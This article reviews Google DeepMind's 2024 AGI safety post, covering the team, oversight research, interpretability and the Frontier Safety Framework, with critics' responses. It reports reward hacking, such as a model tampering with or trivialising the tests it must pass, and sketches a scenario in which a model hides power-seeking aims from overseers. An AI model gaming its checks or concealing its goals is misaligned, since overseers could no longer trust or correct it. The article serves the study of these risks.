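# Google DeepMind's 2024 Summary of Its AGI Safety and Alignment Work

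## The post, the team that wrote it and the problem it addresses

On 20 August 2024, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, three researchers at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, published an overview of their team's work on the dangers of very capable AI. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* covers, by topic, what the team put out in 2023 and the first part of 2024, and briefly explains why each project seemed worth doing and how it turned out. They posted it on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites that many AI safety researchers read, and in October on the team's blog. The blog version adds "October 2024" to the title but is otherwise the same, apart from the greetings to forum readers.

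AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Some critics think the term is too vague to be useful. When the team published a longer paper on AGI safety in 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, objected that the concept was too vague to evaluate scientifically. A Google spokesperson replied in a statement to Fortune (2025) that the paper's approach works under more than one definition. That reply has some merit, because most of the work in the 2024 post concerns particular abilities and training methods, and little of it depends on exactly where AGI begins.

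### The team

Shah and colleagues describe their group as the main one at Google DeepMind working on "technical approaches to existential risk from AI systems". The team does research and engineering, while other people at the company handle most of the policy and ethics work. DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, and the 2024 group grew out of two older teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment.

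When the post was published, the team had two parts. AGI Alignment contained the subteams that studied how to supervise models and how to examine their internal workings. Frontier Safety was responsible for the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's published procedure for detecting and responding to dangerous capabilities in its models. It also built and ran the tests that the procedure requires.

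Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, was the team's executive sponsor, the senior person who backs a team within the company. Legg also leads an internal AGI Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Shah switched to AI safety in the fourth year of a computer science PhD, according to *Rohin Shah*, a profile page from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

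Dragan also ran AI Safety and Alignment, the larger organization that included the team. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) reported the organization's launch that February and described Dragan as a Berkeley professor who had worked on safety at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. Besides the AGI team, the organization included Gemini Safety, which did the safety training of the current Gemini models, and Voices of All in Alignment, which worked on techniques for serving people with different values and viewpoints. The groups' work was not strictly separated, and some of the AGI team's projects also aimed at safety practices that Google could try immediately.

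In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving about 90 people out of DeepMind and closer to its lobbying and policy staff. Despite the headline, they were the AI responsibility team, not the team that wrote the post. Shah and colleagues list the company's Ethics and Responsibility teams as separate groups they collaborate with.

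The post gives the AGI team's growth rate but not its size. The team grew by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% in 2024 up to August, so it almost doubled in about twenty months (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90). When a forum reader asked for the headcount, the team replied that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted, and that this excluded people working on present-day safety or on resistance to attacks. The growth rates are based on one way of counting, which the team called arbitrary in the same reply, though other ways would probably give similar rates. If so, the team had between 16 and 26 members at the start of 2023.

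A team of 30 to 50 people is small for a company of Google's size, but it would be 5 to 8% of the technical AI safety field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post that counts organizations and their staff, estimates that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents worldwide in 2025.

### The problem

Most of the team's work concerns large language models, the kind of system behind Gemini and ChatGPT. A developer first trains a neural network to predict the next word fragment in an enormous body of text. The resulting network can continue almost any document, but it is not yet a good assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

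So developers train it further on human judgments, a method with the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same request, say for an explanation of a tax form, and a person marks the better one. From many thousands of such choices a second network, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score. In the usual version, if answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers A at

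1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. The developer then adjusts the language model so that it writes answers with higher scores. If people kept choosing the plain explanation of the tax form over the pompous one, the model starts to write plainly.

The method depends on accurate scores. Specification gaming is behavior that meets an objective as literally stated but doesn't achieve its intended purpose. In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing video game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing and catching fire, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. Similarly, a language model rewarded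 for writing code that passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Researchers usually call it reward hacking when a model exploits errors in its training signal in this way.

Goal misgeneralization is harder to spot because it can happen even when nothing is wrong with the training signal. The model behaves well throughout training, then competently pursues a wrong goal in a new situation. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent skillfully avoided obstacles and ran to the right end, often ignoring the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so scoring those levels more carefully would not have distinguished the two goals.

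Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization can both lead to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In misuse, by contrast, a person intends the harm, as when someone asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen and a capable and obedient model provides it. The team's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds two more categories of risk, mistakes and structural risks, but concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

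In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that solving misalignment may make misuse worse. A system that reliably pursues its user's goals does so for a bad user too, and they think that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They argue that some ways of aligning a system would in principle not add to this risk, and they look to robustness, methods for controlling AI systems and above all good governance to contain the rest. If they are right, a team that worked only on alignment could increase the risk of misuse. The team at Google DeepMind had people working on both problems in 2024, though they were unevenly spread. Shah and colleagues say that Frontier Safety had so far dealt mainly with misuse and was only beginning to address misalignment.

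Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Misuse of AI could cause either, for instance through an engineered pandemic. Misalignment could too, if AI systems more capable than people came to control things people need and could no longer be switched off.

People disagree about how likely misalignment is to go that far, and the head of the team is not among the pessimists. In an interview published in June 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a long-running podcast, Shah said (speaking personally, not for Google) that the arguments make catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a great deal of work, but not something to expect by default. One of those arguments is that if raters reward answers that merely look right, training will produce models that deceive. Shah agrees that this could easily happen.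 But he thinks companies will train on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so he would predict a model that cheats to get a high score at the end of the week. Trying to take over the world would require a much longer-term goal. He grants that deceit learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and says he knows of no argument that rules this out. His view is also less reassuring if training tasks are likely to become much longer.

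Shah is also optimistic because he thinks many of the problems will show up early, while there is still time to work on them. Some might not, since a model could behave well until it has the power to succeed at something else, and he accepts that safety methods must hold up against such a model. He puts little weight on the good behavior of current systems, though many people see it as the main reason not to worry. He was originally alarmed by the prospect of superhuman models whose arguments people struggle to follow, or whose reasoning is too alien to monitor. Current models are not like that, so success with them is weak evidence about later ones. The team's progress is therefore hard to measure. Much of the work in the 2024 post is for systems that did not yet exist, and the experiments use stand-ins for them.

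### Three bets

Shah and colleagues name three "big bets" for the previous year and a half. The team had published its earlier priorities in slides from March 2023.

Amplified oversight, the first item on the team's list, is meant to provide the right learning signal so that training does not produce models that pose catastrophic risks. The problem with human raters gets worse as tasks get harder. Someone who can tell which of two explanations of a tax form is better may, when comparing two long programs or two proofs in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, reward whichever looks more convincing. Amplified oversight means supervising a single output nearly as well as a human could who understood all the AI's reasons for producing it, even where the AI is far more capable than any human. Most researchers call this scalable oversight, but the team avoids that term because it might suggest covering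 huge numbers of cases, which is a separate problem.

Frontier safety work tries to find out whether a model could cause a catastrophe. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their day. Researchers give the model a dangerous task under controlled conditions, such as a hacking exercise, and see how far it gets. A model that lacks the relevant abilities can't use them to do great harm, whatever its goals and whoever is using it, so this work is useful even if alignment isn't solved. It gives researchers more time to work on alignment, but only as long as models keep failing the tests and the tests are good.

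The third bet is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations go on inside a neural network. The team calls it a "potential enabler" of both frontier safety and alignment. It could reveal an ability that the tests had missed, or show that a model gives the right answers for the wrong reasons. Of the three bets, it has the least direct effect on safety, since its value depends on somebody else being able to use the results.

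Members of the team largely choose their own projects, provided they can persuade Shah that the work has a decent chance of making AI safer and can find enough colleagues to do it with. Frontier Safety assigns people to tasks more often. Shah has guessed that his own views account for about half of the team's priorities, though he described that number as completely made up. The three bets therefore partly reflect many researchers' separate judgments. The post also covers work outside the bets on causal models of agents, on single questions that might grow into longer programs, and with collaborators elsewhere.

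The team has since changed a lot. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still describe it as Google DeepMind's main group working on existential risk, but by then Frontier Safety had spread across many teams at Google.

The 2024 post is a team's account of its own work, written by three people employed by the company whose models they assess, and parts of it read that way. They call their set of dangerous capability tests the broadest published so far, and they say they take pride in "currently setting the bar on transparency" about such tests. They are also frank about disappointments, including a tool that fewer people used than they had hoped and a line of research they had decided to stop funding. That frankness is a reason to trust their good faith, but a weaker reason to trust their assessment of the projects they still believed in, and they also chose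 what to include. The post is mostly a list of publications, so it gives little idea of the day-to-day safety work on Google's products, which the company seldom writes up.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah recommends third-party evaluators with real access to a company, who could spend a long time on the details without the biases he expects in people who work there. Few outsiders have had that kind of access, but anyone can read the papers behind the post. For instance, Shah and colleagues write that their tests of Gemini 1.5 were enough to "rule out extreme risk with high confidence". Whether the tests were enough depends on which tasks the testers set, how hard they tried to get the model to succeed, and how close it came.

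## Which 2023 priorities were kept, renamed or dropped

The team's March 2023 slides, published seventeen months before the post by Shah and colleagues, come from a talk at a seminar for people training in AI safety research. The team described them as work in progress that DeepMind had not officially endorsed. It also changed the title, which had called them a "strategy", because some readers thought they covered everything the team had to say about alignment. The slides are still detailed enough to show how much of the 2024 program was new.

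### The 2023 outline

The team expected AGI to come from scaled-up versions of existing models, trained first on text and then on human judgments, with few further fundamental advances. It thought such a system would plausibly be goal-directed, pursuing a goal coherently in new situations. It also expected the system to become situationally aware at some point, knowing that it was running on a computer and that people were training it.

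The slides then describe how AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, if it caused one. Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization together produce a system that plans ahead and seeks power, with goal misgeneralization contributing slightly more. This happens mostly during training on human judgments, because that stage makes models more goal-directed and rewards planning more than text prediction does. The system hides its aims because revealing them would make it harder to gain power, and researchers can't read its internal workings well enough to notice. Warning signs may appear, but the people in charge don't understand them in time. The team said it was uncertain how likely this scenario was in absolute terms. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects the forum posts in which the team worked out the scenario the year before the slides.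 Vika is the forum name of team member Victoria Krakovna.

The slides also compare this view with that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. The team agreed that a model's abilities might carry over to new situations better than its good behavior, and that a correct training signal would not be enough. It did not accept that cooperation to slow AI down was impossible, and it considered interpretability very hard but feasible.

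The plan was to find the points where training goes wrong, such as by rewarding deception, and redirect it there. Developers have some advantages because they can restart training, choose all the data the model sees and perhaps use interpretability tools to examine and change its goals. The team hoped its methods would only have to work while a model was still becoming misaligned, and did not expect to need them against an already misaligned superintelligence. One forum reader objected that the model also has an advantage, because it only has to succeed once.

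The slides divide the work into components and enablers. Components are methods for building an aligned model. Some concern outer alignment, which means getting the training signal to reward what the developers want. Others concern inner alignment, which means getting the trained model to stick to that aim in new situations. Enablers are methods for detecting dangerous properties in a model, such as misaligned reasoning or a sudden gain in ability. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, is a component because developers would train the model on the judge's verdicts. A hacking test is an enabler. It doesn't change the model, but developers can use it to learn how much depends on the components working. The team was less confident than OpenAI that components would work by default, so it relied more on enablers.

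### The comparison

The slides already listed scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability and capability evaluations as "particularly big bets". The three bets of 2024 therefore continue these earlier ones, though two of them changed.

| Item in the 2023 outline | Role in 2023 | In the 2024 post | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight, including debate | Component (outer alignment) | A big bet, under the name amplified oversight | Kept and renamed |
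| Sparrow, a research chatbot | Component (outer alignment) | Nothing | Not mentioned |
| Process-based feedback | Component (outer alignment) | A passing reference under causal work | Mentioned, no results |
| Mitigating goal misgeneralization | Component (inner alignment) | A short theoretical paper on the problem; mitigations still to come | Kept as an aim |
| Red-teaming | Component (inner alignment) | Nothing under that name; some student papers on jailbreaks | Not mentioned |
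| Mechanistic interpretability | Enabler | A big bet | Kept |
| Cross-examination | Enabler | One simple version | Kept, then passed to other teams |
| Capability evaluations | Enabler | A big bet, within frontier safety | Kept and expanded |
| Predicting sudden capability changes | Enabler | No more investment in the "science of deep learning" | Dropped by statement |
| Detecting goal-directedness | Enabler | Algorithms for discovering agents | Kept as causal work |
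| Internal outreach | A project in its own right | Nothing | Not mentioned |

Capability evaluations grew the most. In 2023 Mary Phuong led them within the Alignment team, and Allan Dafoe's Strategy & Governance team also worked on them. By August 2024 they had become part of a Google-wide safety procedure, and Dafoe was one of the AGI team's four leaders. The purpose of the evaluations had also shifted. In the 2023 slides, which are about misalignment, evaluations were meant to show when a model had become capable enough for misalignment to be dangerous. The Frontier Safety group of 2024 had worked mainly on misuse, so this growth doesn't mean that the team had made equal progress on misalignment.

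Scalable oversight, by contrast, became narrower. In 2023 the heading covered both debate and Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained on human ratings and that could cite evidence for its factual claims, which made them easier for raters to check. In 2024 the heading covered only debate, and its new definition left out large-scale monitoring.

The only item the team says it dropped is predicting sudden changes in capability. Its 2023 example was grokking, in which a network fairly suddenly learns to handle new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. After publishing a study of grokking, the team decided not to do more of this kind of research because the hoped-for safety benefits had mostly not appeared and other work looked more promising. Shah and colleagues would still like to see other people do it.

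Two smaller enablers were kept in new places. One, goal-directedness, continued as research on causal models, including algorithms for finding the parts of a system that behave like agents. The other, cross-examination, means questioning a model in several ways and checking whether its answers agree. Farquhar led a *Nature* paper on what the post calls a "maximally simple case" of it, which used the consistency of a model's answers to predict which were false. Other teams at Google then adopted the method.

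The biggest gap is in inner alignment. The 2023 slides ranked goal misgeneralization as the slightly larger source of risk, but neither of the inner alignment components has a section in the 2024 post. The post includes a short paper on how a model that learned the wrong goal might come to seek power, but presents methods for preventing this as future work. A forum reader had noticed the weakness in March 2023, commenting that "mitigating goal misgeneralization" sounded more like a problem statement than a component of research. The team was not ignoring the problem, since interpretability and cross-examination could help detect a misgeneralized goal, but detecting a wrong goal doesn't show how to train a model without one.

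### Irving's departure

In 2023 Geoffrey Irving led Scalable Alignment, the team that did most of the work on components. Irving left DeepMind that December and started at the UK government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024, according to Irving's *Reflections on AISI*. The institute's chair had announced on 5 February, in a progress report titled *AI Safety Institute*, that Irving was joining as a research director (Hogarth, 2024). Irving later became the institute's chief scientist, and in June 2026 launched an alignment nonprofit called Sequent. Its launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, lists founders from the institute and from Timaeus, another alignment research group. Two weeks later Irving renamed the nonprofit Resolution because a startup was already using the name Sequent (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

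The slides list three projects under Irving's team: Sparrow, process-based feedback and red-teaming. None has its own heading in the 2024 post. Debate, the idea for which Irving is best known, stayed and became the center of the oversight work, so his departure may have mattered less than the arrival of better models. Sparrow was a 2022 research prototype, and early in 2023 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was still talking about a "private beta" later that year, according to The Decoder's *Google may use Deepmind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor*. Google released a different chatbot, Bard, that March. Once the company had a chatbot with its own safety staff, an alignment team had little reason to maintain another.

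Irving has since criticized how AI companies choose their safety research. When leaving DeepMind, Irving believed that most of the safety work worth doing fitted better inside a company with access to the best models, but now calls that "a bad take". Irving thinks safety teams at AI companies pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because they favor work that only a company can do, and partly because of culture and "a dose of groupthink". The criticism is not specific to Google DeepMind. The team did keep the same three bets from 2023 to 2024, which is consistent with the criticism, but seventeen months is a short time in research, and a team that replaced its main bets that quickly would probably not have tested them properly.

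### Unpublished work

Shah and colleagues listed "key work published", so a project could be going well and still not appear. Its absence is informative only if the project, had it continued, would have produced a paper by August 2024.

Process-based feedback, which rewards a model for how it does a task as well as for the result, continued under another name. The post mentions it only once, as something that the causal research was helping to develop. Five months later, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method that one of its authors has described on the forum as formerly known as process supervision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model's early steps earn credit for the rewards that later steps bring in, so it can learn to prepare a trick now and benefit from it later. MONA removes that credit and rewards each step separately, based partly on how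 useful an overseer expects the step to be and never on how things actually turned out.

In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of good ones. The method can't stop a trick that takes a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected answers. It may also reduce performance, because a model won't learn good plans whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems. Still, the team had clearly not abandoned process-based feedback in 2024, and the project was probably already under way, given how soon the paper followed.

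Talking to colleagues about alignment seldom leads to a paper, and nothing in the post suggests that this internal outreach stopped. In 2022 the team ran a two-hour workshop at DeepMind with more than 100 attendees, and in 2023 Shah expected to have the most impact by advising an AI company, probably DeepMind, on how to align its systems. The team's later publications are also an incomplete record of its work. In their July 2026 update, Shah and Farquhar say that most of the oversight team's effort goes into debate experiments that it has not yet published.

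In the forum discussion of the 2024 post, a reader asked why the team seemed to do so little practical safety work, meaning red-teaming (deliberately searching for inputs that make current models misbehave) and training methods that fix the weaknesses it exposes. The reader argued that such work solves real problems and fails quickly when it is wrong, whereas it took six years to test debate in an experiment, which then went worse than expected. The reader also argued that tools for controlling today's models should roughly keep pace as models improve, and that a company like DeepMind, with its computing power and full access to its own models, is better placed to do this work than a university.

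A team member replied that Google DeepMind does a lot of practical safety work, including automated red-teaming by the Gemini Safety group. The company usually doesn't publish it, because most of the effort goes into making existing techniques work in a product. Shah later told Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, that this process has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, and that a change meant to improve safety can cause unforeseen problems with other constraints.

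The team member disagreed that practical work should be the AGI team's main focus. Most of it has little to do with misalignment, and they guessed that doing nothing else would slow the research by a factor of about ten. Some practical work was worthwhile because it reveals problems researchers would not have anticipated and gives them experience applying their methods. The theory still gave strong reasons to pursue debate, and the disappointing experiments showed what needed fixing.

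The reply was that practical work should not be the main thing "at least while models are still not that capable". By 2026 the team had changed its approach. Shah and Farquhar write that it used to avoid Gemini's current priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks, but that part of the team now works closely with the Gemini groups. They think today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for progress on alignment to carry over. The forum reader had made much the same argument two years earlier, when it was weaker because models were less like the ones the team was worried about. But the team's old policy also left it with less experience with production models when it changed course.

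## Critical capability levels and the Frontier Safety Framework

Google published the first version of the Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, three months before the post. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called it exploratory in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* and hoped to have it fully in place by early 2025. It follows an approach that AI companies were then calling responsible capability scaling. A company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests for them as its models improve, and strengthens its protections before a model acquires them. Anthropic had published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI had followed in December. Google has since revised its framework three times, and the revisions help show how well the team's 2024 defense of it has held up.

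### From a path to harm to a threshold

A critical capability level (CCL) is a level of ability at which a model may pose heightened risk unless its developer takes measures against that risk. Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a CCL by identifying the main paths through which a model could cause a given kind of harm, then finding "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to do so".

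The critical capability level (CCL) for biological weapons is the ability to give a non-expert significantly more help in developing a known threat than they could get by other means. Many known biological threats are out of reach for people without training, who don't know how much harm a biological agent could do or how to obtain and misuse it. A model that supplied this knowledge would remove that obstacle. A model that only repeats what is in an encyclopedia doesn't reach the level, because non-experts can already get that information elsewhere.

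The method produced two levels for cybersecurity because attackers face two obstacles, time and skill. People with little expertise can already attack poorly protected organizations, but each attack takes time, so one level covers a model that can automate these attacks at scale. Attacking a country's critical infrastructure takes rare skill, so the other covers a model that can enable amateurs to do it. Version 1.0 of the framework has seven levels in all.

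| Domain | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy 1 | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Amateur enablement 1 | Significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Expert enablement 1 | Significantly help an expert (PhD or above) develop new threats that could cause a very severe incident |
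| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organizations with limited security |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks |
| Machine learning R&D | Level 1 | Significantly accelerate research at a leading AI lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Machine learning R&D | Level 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labor |

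The list includes the two machine learning levels, though neither describes a harmful act, because anyone who controlled a model at either level could use it to build others that might reach the remaining levels.

A model's abilities include anything people could foreseeably get it to do with further training or scaffolding (surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). A model that refuses to help with weapons can therefore still be at a critical capability level (CCL), because someone who stole it could train the refusals away.

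All seven levels concern misuse. Even the autonomy level covers what a person could do with a self-copying model, but not a model that copies itself against its developer's wishes. When a critic raised this, Shah agreed that the framework did not yet deal with misaligned AI and said the team had started with deliberate misuse because it seemed likely to appear first.

### Effective compute and the safety buffer

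Google's procedure depends on early warning evaluations, tests designed so that a model passes them some time before it reaches a CCL. A pass therefore indicates that the model may be approaching that level. In version 1.0 Google aimed to run the tests for every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's main training run.

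Effective compute combines model size, the amount of training data, the computation used and the quality of the algorithms into one number. Suppose Google trained the last model it tested with an amount of computation C. It uses 3C to train the next one, with new methods that need only half as much computation for the same result. The old methods would have needed 2 × 3C = 6C to train an equally good model. Effective compute has therefore risen sixfold and a test is due, although Google has only tripled the computation it uses.

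Google estimates that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The upper figure fits a common rule of thumb that training computation is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data. Developers tend to increase both together, so six times the computation gives a model √6 ≈ 2.4 times as large. In the example, better algorithms contribute a factor of two and computation only triples, so the model would grow only √3 ≈ 1.7 times, which makes size alone a poor guide to when a test is due.

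The three-month rule exists because fine-tuning uses little computation but can add abilities. Shah later explained that the team also meant the rule to cover models already in use, which can improve when people find better prompts or scaffolding.

To leave a safety buffer, Google planned to make the tests easy enough that a model would pass them while it was still at least a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the CCL. If a model would reach the CCL at effective compute K, it should pass the tests by K/6 at the latest. So if a model with effective compute E fails them, E must be below K/6. The next test comes at 6E, which is below K, so no model should cross the CCL between two tests.

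This gives Google notice, but not necessarily much time. Suppose K is 60 units, so that a model passes from 10 units upward. A model at 9 units fails. The next one, at 54 units, passes, but an increase of only 11% would take it to the CCL. If Google happened to test a model at exactly 10 units, it would have the full factor of six to prepare. A forum reader commenting on the 2024 post asked whether the team was confident that the buffer left enough time for security measures, since secure supply chains and staff vetting take a long time to set up. The schedule alone doesn't justify that confidence. Google would also need to test more often than planned, make the tests easier to pass, or be willing to wait.

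The buffer also works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah argued that they do, because developers can roughly predict what the next model will be able to do from the computation and labor that will go into it. He expects this to remain true even if AI begins to speed up AI research, though progress would then take less calendar time. He does not think a model's inclinations are predictable in this way. Small changes late in training could make one version behave much worse than the last, so a safety argument that relies on good behavior needs fresh tests. The buffer therefore suits misuse better than misalignment, since misuse risk depends mainly on what a model can do and misalignment risk also depends on what it tends to do.

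### Protections without a map

When a model passed the warning tests, Google would write a response plan based on the results and its intended use of the model. Version 1.0 has two separate scales for the protections in such a plan. Security levels concern theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, and deployment levels concern what users can get a released model to do.

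| Scale | Level | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 0 | Standard industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication |
| Security | 1 | Limited access to the most valuable models' weights, and records of each model's origin that nobody can forge |
| Security | 2 | No individual outside the core research team can get at the weights alone, apart from exceptions for business need |
| Security | 3 | Access only through hardened, closely logged workstations |
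| Security | 4 | Weights generally inaccessible to people, with specialized hardware to resist well-funded attackers |
| Deployment | 0 | Ordinary safety training and filters |
| Deployment | 1 | The industry's full set of safeguards against the particular ability, with periodic attempts to break them |
| Deployment | 2 | Release only after testers have shown that the safeguards meet a target set in advance |
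| Deployment | 3 | High confidence that nobody can access the ability at all |

Google did not connect these scales to the CCLs, so readers could not tell which protections a model with a given ability would need. "Amateur enablement level 1", for example, is unrelated to security level 1 or deployment level 1. Google also noted that the technical means for the highest deployment level were still an open research problem, so it could not have promised that level for any CCL.

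Shah and colleagues acknowledged the gap in August 2024, writing that mapping CCLs to mitigations was a key part of the pilot and a high priority for them.

### The dispute over commitments

The main criticism came within days of publication from Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on their safety practices. In *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* (2024), he observed that Google often used the word "aim" in the framework but never used "commit". He found the testing plans reasonable and was glad to see a company discuss them, but thought Google shouldn't get much credit without commitments. He also thought the missing map made commitments impossible. Google could promise to run tests on time, but it had not described any protections precisely enough to promise them.

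When the team defended the framework in its August post, a forum reader called the lack of commitments "really alarming" and set out a fuller argument:

1. If DeepMind might build AGI within a few years, it should be able to state exactly what would make it stop.
2. The framework contains no such statement. If a model passes the warning tests, Google will "formulate a response plan", with unspecified contents.
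3. Some unspecified action is hardly better than none, so this is a baseline of zero and better practices can't grow out of it.
4. The youth of the science makes matters worse. If nobody knows how to make these systems safe, that is a reason not to build them, and a poor excuse for building them without commitments.

Shah and colleagues had already conceded most of the second point in the post, where they agreed that the framework doesn't include commitments. They didn't mind this because the science was at an early stage and best practices would have to change, and because "what we care about is whether the work is actually done". As evidence of the work, they cited the dangerous capability tests that Google had run on Gemini 1.5 and reported. Shah had told Stein-Perlman much the same in May, saying that the team preferred to try the framework out and fix its problems first.

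The concession arguably went too far, because version 1.0 has a clause about stopping. If a model reached the warning thresholds before the right protections were ready, Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise tests. Both options were meant to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security and that Google released no model at a CCL without appropriate deployment measures. The reader's third point leaves out this clause, which commits Google to more than an unspecified response.

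Still, it is hard to see how Google could have broken this commitment. The clause requires "appropriate" protections, and without a map from CCLs to mitigations, Google could decide what was appropriate. It could also run more precise tests instead of pausing. Outsiders would have had no standard for checking whether Google had kept its word, so the critics were right about the practical effect.

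The argument that the science is too young for firm commitments is convincing for particular measures, since a company that promised a certain kind of filter in 2024 might later be stuck with a bad one. It is less convincing for a commitment to stop, because a company can promise to wait for adequate protections without knowing what they will be. But it does need to know which test results should count as a warning, and in 2024 that was uncertain too. A firm promise tied to a poor test could halt a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. This uncertainty is a reason to make the first promises modest and revise them openly, but hardly a reason to make none.

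Outsiders could check whether Google was doing the tests, because it published results, but not whether it was applying the protections, because by Google's account no model was yet close to needing them. Advance commitments are mainly meant for times when stopping is expensive, which is when a company's willingness to stop is truly tested.

### How Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies compared

In 2024 critics compared the framework with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels, tiers of protection that increase with a model's abilities. Stein-Perlman considered this policy the most promising of the three, although Anthropic had not yet defined the tests and protections for the fourth tier, where the most serious risks would begin. He thought OpenAI had set its danger thresholds far too high.

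A commenter objected that the ranking rewarded Anthropic for leaving out the hardest part and penalized OpenAI for attempting it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also viewed OpenAI more favorably. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), he reasoned that OpenAI's plan would be pretty good if the company followed its spirit.

The policies differed most on a company's own use of its models. This matters because a misaligned model could do a lot of damage inside the company that built it, where it may write code and have access to internal systems. In Stein-Perlman's reading, Anthropic treated internal deployment like external deployment, while OpenAI had almost no protections for it. Google's text was ambiguous, but Shah clarified that "deployment" meant external deployment unless otherwise stated. He also pointed out that deployment level 2 included some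 monitoring of internal use. Stein-Perlman replied that the monitoring was aimed at employees who might misuse a model, whereas he was more worried about a scheming model.

Google also differs in scale. Shah and colleagues stress that it has many separate deployments of language models, while the other companies had a single chatbot and an API. They were proud to have shown that such a policy can work in a very large company. One of Stein-Perlman's readers worried that Google might find it hard to make everyone comply, because several major teams and dozens of projects were adapting powerful models.

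At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier AI safety policies, and twelve had done so by late 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it advised Google on version 1.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework.

### What the revisions changed

| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
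|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | Aim: every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning | "Regularly" | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and after material gains in ability | As in 3.0, with lighter checks to decide whether a full assessment is necessary |
| If protections aren't ready | Hold, or additional protocols | The response plan "may" include a hold | No hold clause; release requires an approved safety case | No hold clause; release requires an approved risk assessment, with a safety case at a CCL |
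| Security for each CCL | Not assigned | Assigned for misuse CCLs | Assigned, except for misalignment | Raised for three CCLs |
| Misalignment | Future work | Two exploratory levels | The same two, for illustration only | One tracked level with its own review process |

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) supplied much of the missing mapping from capability levels to security levels. Google replaced its own security scale with a 1-to-5 scale from RAND, an American research institute. The framework recommended level 2 for models that could help with cyberattacks or with attacks using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that fully automate it.

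The recommended security level for weapons and cyberattacks is surprisingly low. In version 1.0, Google had equated the first step above its status quo with roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. Google says that the people such a model would help most in making weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it, and that for cyberattacks, the innovation lost to stronger security might outweigh its benefits.

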